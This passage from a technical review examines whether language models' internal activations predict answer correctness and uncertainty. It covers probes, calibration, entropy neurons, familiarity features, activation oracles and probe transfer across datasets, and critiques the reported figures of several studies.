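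The regression had an advantage because it was trained on human data, while the researchers used the output measures without adjusting them. It may also have learned which topics people find hard, without detecting any uncertainty in the model. The result shows that activations contain more information about human uncertainty than the output probabilities do, but some of that information may be about the question rather than the model's uncertainty.

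A signal can match human uncertainty without predicting correctness. If nearly everyone in a survey wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the entropy of their answers is close to zero. People may also be divided on an obscure fact that a model has learned well. In both cases, a signal that matched human uncertainty perfectly would mislead a user. The study's opinion questions had no correct answers. Larger models were more accurate on the factual questions, but their uncertainty was not consistently more like people's.

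Moore and colleagues report that most of the models' signals were better calibrated than people were, but the figures are not directly comparable because they were calculated differently. The study averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy on each question for people, but used expected calibration error (ECE) for models. ECE groups the questions first, so overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. The human figure of 0.21 to 0.23 on multiple-choice questions would probably be lower if calculated the same way.

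### Comparison with the maximum probability

One direct way to test whether activations help predict correctness is to compare a probe with the probability the model gives its chosen answer, which requires no extra computation. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) made this comparison in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, using MMLU's multiple-choice questions and four models, three with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

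Their method is based on how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. For each number in the hidden state, they fitted two linear regressions that predict the change at a layer from the whole hidden state at the layer before. One regression used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the other used only questions it had answered wrongly. For a new answer, they calculated which regression fitted the actual change better:

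score = ln [p(change | previous layer, right) / p(change | previous layer, wrong)]

Suppose the regression for right answers predicts a change of 0.5 and the one for wrong answers predicts 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the actual change is 0.4, the score is (0.3² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.2²) = 1. This means the change is e, or about 2.7, times as likely under the regression for right answers as under the one for wrong answers. The researchers calculated such scores throughout the network and used the 100 most informative in a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is correct.

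They also tried two simpler methods. One gave the logistic regression the hidden states directly. The other compared how common each change was among right and wrong answers, ignoring the previous layer. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum probability alone, then of each method combined with it.

| Model | Maximum probability | With hidden states | With changes, ignoring previous layer | With layer-to-layer regressions |
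|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.770 |

The improvement over the maximum probability varied greatly in size, although the paper describes it as consistent. It was large for Qwen3-8B, modest for SmolLM3-3B, only 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and not statistically significant for Ministral-8B. Qwen3-8B differs from the others mainly because its maximum probability is unusually uninformative. With activations included, all four models had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83.

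The regressions between layers seem to add almost nothing. Using the hidden states directly gave nearly the same AUROC, and the method that ignored the previous layer did as well or slightly better. For Llama-3.1-8B, scores from the regressions and from the raw hidden states had a correlation of 0.97, so the two methods ranked the answers in almost the same way.

Calibration gives even less reason to prefer the activations, because the maximum probability was slightly better calibrated in all four models after the researchers rescaled both methods on labelled answers. Rescaling lowered the maximum probability's ECE from between 0.09 and 0.26 to between 0.013 and 0.024. The layer-to-layer method's ECE went from about 0.03 to between 0.023 and 0.027.

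Averaging the hidden states over the question and the one-token answer, instead of using only the answer token, lowered the AUROC of the hidden states by themselves from 0.80 to 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.83 to 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. With a one-letter answer, most of the tokens in the average come from the question, which may dilute the information about the answer.

Activations helped more when the models wrote their own answers to TriviaQA questions. Each model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct, and a simpler probe used the activations from this process. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True). Unlike semantic entropy, the probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so the labels may explain part of its lead.

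## What inside the network carries the signal?

A probe may predict correctness from information that the model never uses. Suppose a model often makes mistakes in chemistry, and its hidden states record each question's subject. A probe can learn that chemistry answers are often wrong and score well on new questions, even if the model computes nothing about its own reliability.

To test whether a model uses information, researchers change its activations during a run and watch the output. They have four common ways to do this:

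- Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, such as the average state in high-confidence runs minus the average in low-confidence runs. If the model uses that direction, its stated confidence should rise.
- Ablation replaces an activation with its average over many runs, which removes whatever was specific to this run. If the output changes, the model needed that information.
- Patching copies an activation from one run into another. If the behaviour of the first run comes with it, the activation is enough to produce that behaviour.
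- Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on another, which shows the route the information takes.

A large enough disturbance anywhere in a network can change the output. Researchers therefore compare each intervention with a control, such as a random vector or the same change at a neighbouring token.

### How a stated confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applied all four methods to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer from an earlier run. After a line break, it asked the model to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71.

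The researchers compared whether the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when it has to write the label, or assesses the answer as soon as it has processed it and retrieves the result later. A hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break after the answer cannot depend on the later request for a rating. If that state already contains an assessment, changing the state should change the rating.

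Steering at the line break raised and lowered the ratings, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon, where the model produces its label, worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect on the ratings, although probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence there.

In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers, which lowered the ratings to the bottom label. They then restored the line break's original state at a single layer. Restoring it at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% when they restored the next token's state. Ablating the line break's state also partly disrupted the ratings.

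To test whether the line break stored only the answer, the researchers swapped its state between questions while leaving the text of each question and answer unchanged. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised low ratings. Both shifts were larger than the changes caused by swapping states between questions with similar ratings.

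Attention-blocking experiments suggest that the assessment passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon. With a shorter prompt, which the model answered with a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than the control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and had this effect at earlier layers.

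In the full prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the colon. Blocking the direct link between them had no effect, probably because the information can take other routes. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token changed 50% of the ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 20% changed, so the line break carries much of the information but perhaps not all of it.

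The paper's figures do not fully support its claim that these interventions kept the activations within their natural range. After strong steering, the line break's new and original states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994, while the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities of 0.998 to 1.000. The conclusion still holds because the same steering changed the control token's state by about as much without affecting the ratings.

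The experiment also tested a model rereading an answer, with a prompt that began by introducing the answer as one the model had given earlier. It shows that the model assesses the answer before being asked for a rating. It is less certain whether a model makes the same assessment while answering, when the prompt doesn't mention a review.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern with weaker steering effects, and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, showed part of it. In Magistral, patching and swapping worked, but ablating the line break had no effect. Probes decoded the stated confidence increasingly well towards the end of the written reasoning, so the model could probably retrieve it from there instead. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low-confidence answers to study.

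Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether the assessment merely repeats the token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. The line break's activations explained another 38%. Gemma computes the probabilities of the first answer token from the final state of the token just before it, but interventions at that earlier token did not affect the stated confidence.

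The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the mean log-probability of the answer tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. A separate evaluation can have its own biases, and the paper cites evidence that models overrate an answer because they have already chosen it.

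### Familiarity, spread and correctness

Signals inside a network can track at least three different things: whether the model has learned about the subject of the question, how widely the next-token distribution spreads over possible tokens, and whether the answer is correct, which is what a user wants to know.

A model can recognize a subject and have a narrow distribution over answers, yet still be wrong. For example, when asked where the basketball player Michael Jordan was born, a model may recognize the name and give a 95% probability to Wilmington, where he grew up, although he was born in Brooklyn.

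Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, similarly distinguish uncertainty from confidence. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no true value to compare it with, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which researchers can check against the facts.

### Neurons that widen the distribution

Some neurons in a network's last layer mainly affect the spread of the next-token probabilities. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in a layer's feed-forward part, and it adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. Most neurons in the last layer raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few that add a long vector but have almost no direct effect on any token's score.

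These entropy neurons work through normalization, which rescales the final hidden state to a standard length before the model computes the token scores. An entropy neuron adds length in directions that barely affect the scores. After rescaling, the part that affects the scores is shorter, so all the scores shrink together.

Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the scores has length 3, and the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length grows from 3 to 5, so after rescaling, the first part is 3/5 as long as it would have been without the neuron. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The probability of the top token falls from 87% to 72%, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats, but the tokens stay in the same order. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67 would have the same effect.

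To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the rescaling factor at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in six other models, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B.

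The effect was clearest on repeated text. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The second copy is easy to predict, so the entropy falls. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first copy reduced the entropy on the second by up to a further 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model's predictions from becoming too extreme. This slightly increases the loss when the top token is right, but avoids a very large loss when it is wrong. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation, which shows that those heads help activate it.

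A second group, token frequency neurons, moves the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little information about what comes next. One such neuron in Pythia 410M moved the output towards these frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model on average predicted common tokens more often than they occur.

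These neurons help explain why token probability works as a confidence signal. They widen the distribution more for some tokens than for others, so they can change which answers look most certain but rarely change the answers themselves. However, training shaped them to predict text well, whether or not the text is true. Kumaran and colleagues place the neurons at the output stage and see their own work as explaining the earlier computation. Neither study traced a path from the assessment after the answer to these neurons.

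### Recognizing a name

Individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and often find that a feature is active only for one kind of content.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Michael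 Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers found the features in the original model and then tested them in the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, while adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. When the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the model could write the unknown-name direction, it declined much less often.

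Individual answers changed in the same way. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The model declined to answer a question about a famous player when the unknown-name direction was added. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain attention heads in later layers collect facts from the last token of a name, and they attend more to familiar names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was familiar.

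The near-total refusal probably overstates the feature's effect in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' main steering vectors were only 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length. The weight-editing test is better evidence of the feature's usual role because it removed a direction instead of adding an unusually large amount of it.

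Familiarity is also a limited guide to correctness. A model can answer two questions about a player correctly and a third incorrectly, and recognizing the name may make it less likely to decline the third. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features that predict errors among the questions the model answered. The best one in the older Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The researchers tested this feature as a classifier, so the result shows that the model's activations contain information about errors but doesn't show that the model uses it.

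### Correctness at successive stages

Liang and colleagues compared how much information about correctness is available at four stages of the computation:

1. The separate contributions of the attention heads and feed-forward parts.
2. The hidden state, which is the sum of those contributions.
3. The token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state.
4. The distribution over meanings, which comes from grouping sampled answers, as in semantic entropy.

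Each stage is computed from the one before it, so in principle anything that can be computed from a later stage can also be computed from an earlier one. Each stage also loses some information. For example, the contributions (1, 2) and (3, 0) add up to the hidden state (4, 2), but so do (2, 1) and (2, 1), so the contributions cannot be recovered from their sum. Normalization removes the length of the hidden state, and grouping by meaning removes the wording.

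A practical method may still be unable to extract the information. Any stage may also lack some of the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct, because that depends partly on facts about the world.

The researchers measured the differences with probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first probe used features from the meanings of one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers. Each later probe kept the previous probe's features and added some from an earlier stage of the computation. The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned models on two sets of factual questions and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

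| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| Token probabilities added | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| Hidden states added | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Separate contributions added | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |

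Adding hidden states raised the AUROC most for Qwen on the factual questions, by 0.024 and 0.036. In the other cases, including tests on the original Qwen model, the gain was at most 0.008. Adding the separate contributions changed the AUROC by no more than 0.009 and lowered it in one case. A probe with more inputs can overfit, even though more information cannot make the best possible prediction worse.

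The gains are small partly because the first probe was already strong. It had 21 answers per question and learned from correctness labels. A user who can sample only one answer might benefit more from the hidden states. The hidden states also helped most on errors the model made with high confidence, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a probe can detect some errors that repeat in every sample.

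Liang and colleagues also divided the last token's hidden state into directions that strongly affect the token scores and directions that barely affect them. The directions with little effect predicted correctness well by themselves but added almost nothing when combined with the others. Entropy neurons write to directions that barely affect the scores, so they could be one source of this information. Because the two sets of directions carry much of the same information, a probe can succeed using directions that have little effect on the output, and its success does not show which information the model relies on.

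### Models that describe activations

Unlike a probe, which gives a score, an activation oracle answers questions in words about the activations of another model, the target. In current versions, the oracle and the target are usually the same chat model with different small sets of added weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. The target reads a prompt, and the researchers save the hidden states of its last ten tokens at one layer.
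2. The oracle receives a different prompt, with ten placeholder tokens followed by a question.
3. At an early layer, the software adds one saved state to the oracle's own state at each placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

If h is the saved state and r is the oracle's own state, step 3 replaces r with

r + |r| × h / |h|

The formula keeps the direction of h but rescales it to the length of r, because training prepared the oracle for inputs of about that length.

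An oracle can be wrong too, so it also needs a confidence signal. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with target models trained to give hints about one of 20 secret words without naming it. The oracle had to name the word from the activations alone. Without them, its input would be the same for every word, and it could be right only one time in 20.

The oracles' written confidence ranked answers poorly and was also badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.56 and 0.78. The Gemma-2-9B oracle nearly always wrote "100" but was right only 21.7% of the time, which alone accounts for its ECE of 0.783. In one example where the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. Self-consistency over 20 samples gave the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

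The researchers got better results by sampling answers or by having the oracle choose from the list of 20 words. For the second method, they calculated the probability of each word and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

| Oracle | Accuracy, 20 written answers | AUROC, 20 written answers | Accuracy, choosing from list | AUROC, choosing from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.829 | 64.6% | 0.940 |
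| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.851 | 53.3% | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.724 | 59.0% | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.887 | 55.0% | 0.959 |

The list helped because most of the oracles' wrong written answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", rather than other secret words. These generic words took probability away from the right one. Choosing from the list found the secret word in a third to a half of these same samples.

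Someone searching for an unknown secret has no such list. In that case, self-consistency was the most reliable signal, and labelled examples for only five secret words were enough to choose a good sampling temperature. With more labelled data, using the rescaled probability of a single answer worked about as well as sampling 20 answers.

An oracle's confidence applies to its description of the target's activations, so even a well-calibrated oracle would not directly show whether the target's answer to a question is correct. For example, an oracle could accurately describe the target as associating Michael Jordan's birth with Wilmington, even though he was not born there.

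An oracle may also reconstruct the text around the saved activations instead of describing anything the text leaves out. Torrielli and colleagues' task guards against this because the secret word never appears in that text. They also report that earlier researchers found about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks too generic to check, so a confidence score for those answers would mean little.

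## Do activation probes hold up on new data?

Researchers usually test a probe on new questions from the dataset it was trained on. In everyday use, people ask language models many other kinds of questions, so a probe also has to work under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a method and the data people apply it to. In an early example, Kadavath and colleagues found that their predictor of correctness was poorly calibrated on new tasks.

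Later papers are hard to compare because their probes differ in activations, prompts, labels and test questions all at once. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time in *From Signals to Transfer*. They used five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and seven datasets in three formats: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (ARC and CommonsenseQA). They took roughly 1,000 questions from each dataset and used 80% of them for training.

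### Simple probes on familiar data

The study compared 19 features. A feature here is the set of numbers that a probe receives as input. Two of the simplest are the last token's hidden state at the final layer and the average hidden state over all layers and answer tokens. Another, the lookback ratio, describes where each attention head draws its information from:

ratio = A_question / (A_question + A_answer)

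A_question is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt, and A_answer is its average attention to a token of the answer so far. A ratio of 0.5 means the two averages are equal.

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, these three features were among the best. A linear probe's AUROC, averaged over all models and datasets, was 0.828 with the average hidden state, 0.824 with the lookback ratio and 0.819 with the last hidden state. More elaborate features did no better. The AUROC was 0.648 with a feature that measures how far each layer's activations lie from those of correct answers, and 0.809 with a separate average for every layer instead of one average over all layers.

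Token probabilities did badly, with an AUROC of 0.583 for entropy and 0.572 for the maximum probability. Dakhmouche and colleagues got 0.65 to 0.81 for the maximum probability on multiple-choice questions. The difference may come from averaging over the whole response, since Srey and colleagues' prompts asked for responses such as "Answer: B", in which most tokens are nearly certain whether or not B is right.

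Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the weak features but did little for the strong ones, and it generally worsened performance on other datasets. For Qwen3-8B, about 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for a useful ranking, and more labels brought only modest gains.

The ranking was better than the calibration. The average hidden state had an ECE of 0.227, and even the best-calibrated feature had an ECE of 0.154. Some of this calibration error may come from the small test sets, which had about 200 answers each, and from stopping training based only on AUROC.

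### Prompts and labels

A probe's success also depends on how much the model reasons before answering. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B to give only the answer, to write one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason step by step. On ARC and CommonsenseQA, probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, although the models' answers were no less accurate. When the models reasoned step by step, probes recovered part of the loss and sometimes did as well as or better than they did with direct answers.

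The researchers suggest that one-sentence explanations add formulaic tokens that carry little information about correctness. Many of the features they use average over the whole response, so these tokens would dilute the signal. But computing the features from only the answer tokens made some work better and others much worse, so dilution is at most part of the reason. On MATH-500, reasoning made Gemma more accurate and easier to probe.

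The labels matter because a probe learns whatever distinction it is trained on. Many studies label short answers automatically by word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Jefferson" and the model writes "Thomas Jefferson was the third president", all the reference words appear in the answer, but only one of the answer's six words appears in the reference. The harmonic mean of these two shares is 0.29, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the correct answer is labelled wrong.

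Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 of Qwen3-8B's answers from each dataset. The table shows how often three automatic methods agreed with that person. Rouge-L measures word overlap, AlignScore is a trained model that scores factual consistency, and the judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
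| Language model judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, word overlap mislabelled almost half of the answers. Probes trained on labels from the judge, Gemini, had the highest AUROC. The study also used Gemini's labels for testing by default, which favours these probes, but its labels closely matched the human checker's, which supports the result.

A model that labels claims well in one kind of text can fail on another. When Gemini checked a sample of claims about books, it labelled every one true, so the researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to label claims in longer texts.

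### From one dataset to another

Srey and colleagues measured transfer by training probes on one dataset and testing them on the others. The table gives average AUROC. The first column covers all five models and the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so a small difference between the first and second columns means little.

| Feature | Same dataset | Another dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
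| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

A probe trained on trivia questions still worked fairly well on science questions with short answers. On yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, the attention features did little better than guessing, and the hidden states lost most of their predictive power. Internal variance was one of the weaker features on familiar data, but it was the best by a wide margin when the format changed.

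Internal variance consists of only three numbers. The first, circular variance, measures how much the direction of the hidden state changes from layer to layer:

circular variance = 1 − | average over layers of h_l / |h_l| |

Here h_l is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens at layer l. The result is 0 if all the layers' vectors point the same way, and about 0.29 for two perpendicular vectors. The second number is the logarithm of the determinant of the layers' covariance matrix, which is larger when the layers vary more independently. The third is the average entropy of the token probabilities.

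A linear probe on these numbers has three weights and a constant, so it has less room to learn the peculiarities of a dataset than a probe on a hidden state, which has thousands of weights. If a model's "yes" answers in the training data are wrong more often than its "no" answers, a hidden-state probe can learn to treat "yes" as a sign of error, and that pattern is useless on a multiple-choice test. Srey and colleagues likewise suggest that the raw features encode biases specific to a task.

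Compressing the activations to a single number creates a different problem. The covariance measure alone had an AUROC of 0.529 on the same dataset, but 0.717 on another dataset of the same format and 0.661 on a different format. The AUROC was higher on the other datasets, but not because distribution shift made the measure more informative. With one number, the probe mainly learns whether higher values mean right or wrong answers, and the researchers found that this direction could reverse from one training set to the next. A measure with an AUROC of 0.70 in the right direction has 0.30 in the wrong one, so an average over both kinds of result is a poor guide to how informative the measure could be.

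Entropy has the same problem. When fitted on one format and tested on another, it had an AUROC of 0.421, which is worse than guessing, even though we know without any training that higher entropy should mean more doubt.

With Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention features also lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of individual features changed substantially. Internal variance was the safest choice for Qwen3-8B, but it may not be for another model.

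### From short answers to long texts

Switching from trivia questions to multiple choice is a smaller change than switching to free writing. Srey and colleagues therefore trained probes on about 7,000 labelled answers from the seven datasets and applied them to free writing. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films. Gemini split the texts into single factual claims, about 500 to 1,000 for each combination of subject area and model, and GPT-5.4 mini labelled the claims.

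For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC on the eight remaining sets of texts, along with two signals that need no training.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
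| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Internal variance, trained on biographies | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The paper concludes that probes trained on short answers are a practical starting point when nobody has labelled any long texts, because they are competitive with semantic entropy and need only one generated text. But token entropy, which also needs only one text and requires no training, did as well as internal variance for Qwen and Llama and slightly better for Gemma. Since token entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, the other two, which come from hidden states, added nothing measurable here.

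A probe trained on biographies also did worse on a second set of biographies. For Qwen3-8B, the probe on the last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.782 on new claims from the first set, but 0.647 on the second. The second set covered other people and used a slightly different prompt. In addition, 67% of its claims were correct, compared with 33% in the first set, and the judge had reference texts only for the first set. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

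The figures for individual subject areas are less certain than the averages. Only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong, so a few errors could change the AUROC for books considerably.

### When the training questions are too easy

A probe learns to detect errors from examples of the model's errors, and a strong model may make very few on the training questions. Suppose a model answers 970 of 1,000 training questions correctly. A probe can get a low loss by giving nearly every answer about a 97% probability of being correct. On harder questions, where the model is right a quarter of the time, these probabilities are far too high.

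Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, deliberately created this situation. They trained probes on 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions that a smaller Llama model had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B all scored over 90% on these questions. The researchers then tested the probes on GPQA and on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. When the probe read Llama's hidden state before the answer, its ECE on GPQA was 0.728. Llama's accuracy was 24.7%, so the probe's average estimate must have been about 97%.

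Writing harder questions is the obvious solution, but GPQA alone cost around $120,000 to build, and later models may meet the same questions in their training data. The researchers instead made the model worse at the easy questions:

1. They changed a copy of the model so that it made more errors. One method, dropout, sets a random share of the activations in the attention layers to zero. The other, unlearning, trains the copy in the direction that raises its loss on easy questions.
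2. They recorded the copy's hidden states on the easy questions and labelled its answers right or wrong.
3. They fitted a probe to these recordings.
4. They applied the probe to the original, unchanged model.

The copy must stay close to the original, because a probe fitted to one model's hidden states does not generally work on another's. The researchers chose the amount of damage without using any hard questions, by picking the setting at which the probe's predictions on easy questions varied most. The table gives results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer.

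| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary probe | ECE, unlearning | ECE, dropout | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | 24.7% | 0.551 | 0.306 | 0.179 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.399 | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma | 32.3% | 0.610 | 0.324 | 0.533 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 36.6% | 0.455 | 0.212 | 0.100 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
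| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.261 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | 52.6% | 0.406 | 0.176 | 0.274 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

Dropout and unlearning both lowered the ECE in all six cases. Across 12 cases, which include the probes that read the state before the answer, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning in 10.

The improvement comes mostly from lower confidence. Dropout raised the AUROC in six of the 12 cases, all of them cases where the ordinary probe was close to guessing, and lowered it in the other six. The Brier scores are still poor, since the dropout probes beat a constant forecast of 50% in only four cases.

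On ARC-Easy, where the models were right 93–98% of the time, dropout made calibration worse in five of six cases. For Phi-4, it raised the ECE of the probe that reads the state after the answer from 0.008 to 0.181. Unlearning hurt calibration less there, so Hager and colleagues suggest using it when hard questions are rare. The right choice therefore depends on how hard users' questions will be, and the probe itself is partly meant to estimate that.

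### Programs as a harder case

Code is easy to label, because a program either passes its tests or fails. It is also hard for a probe to judge, since one wrong character in a long program can make the program fail. For a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on more than 10,000 programs per model from each of two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench tests whether programs use software libraries correctly. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same benchmark, using the shorter of two BigCodeBench prompts.

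| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token of the response | LiveCodeBench, last token of the code | BigCodeBench, last token of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.903 | 0.684 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.861 | 0.637 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.798 | 0.891 | 0.638 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.854 | 0.731 |

The results on LiveCodeBench are excellent, but much of the information was already present at the first token, before the model had written any code, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the problem is. Klassert's figures for a subset of about 7,300 programs by Qwen3-Coder allow a rough check. Of the wrong programs, 11% were for easy problems, 47% for medium ones and 42% for hard ones. The corresponding shares of the correct programs work out at about 53%, 37% and 9%. Ranking these programs by problem difficulty alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.77. The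 probe did better than that, so it also detected something else, but comparing its AUROC with the 0.5 expected from chance exaggerates how much it detects about the code itself.

The same kind of probe performed much worse on BigCodeBench, even though its training data came from that benchmark. Changing the benchmark reduced performance further in some settings, and Klassert concludes that this remains a problem for real software projects.

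More complex probes did not help. A recurrent network that read the hidden states of every code token did worse on LiveCodeBench than a probe on a single token, for all four models. The simple probe was also well calibrated. On a separate collection of Qwen3-Coder's programs, its Brier score was 59% lower than that of a forecast that always gives the average success rate. The best method for rescaling the model's own confidence lowered the score by 47%.

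Klassert also tried to find the faulty line in programs known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three lines that the probe rated most suspicious included a faulty one 81% of the time. This result depends heavily on how many lines are labeled faulty. In Qwen3-Coder's wrong programs, 42% of lines were. If every program had that share, three lines chosen at random would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, with a share of 17%, the figure would be 43%.

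### Recall or truth?

Probes could fail on new data because they detect recall rather than correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject. Recalled answers are usually right, so a probe that detects recall can appear to detect truth. But it would also rate an answer as correct when the model recalls a false association. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly answer that he began his political career there, but also wrongly answer that he was born there.

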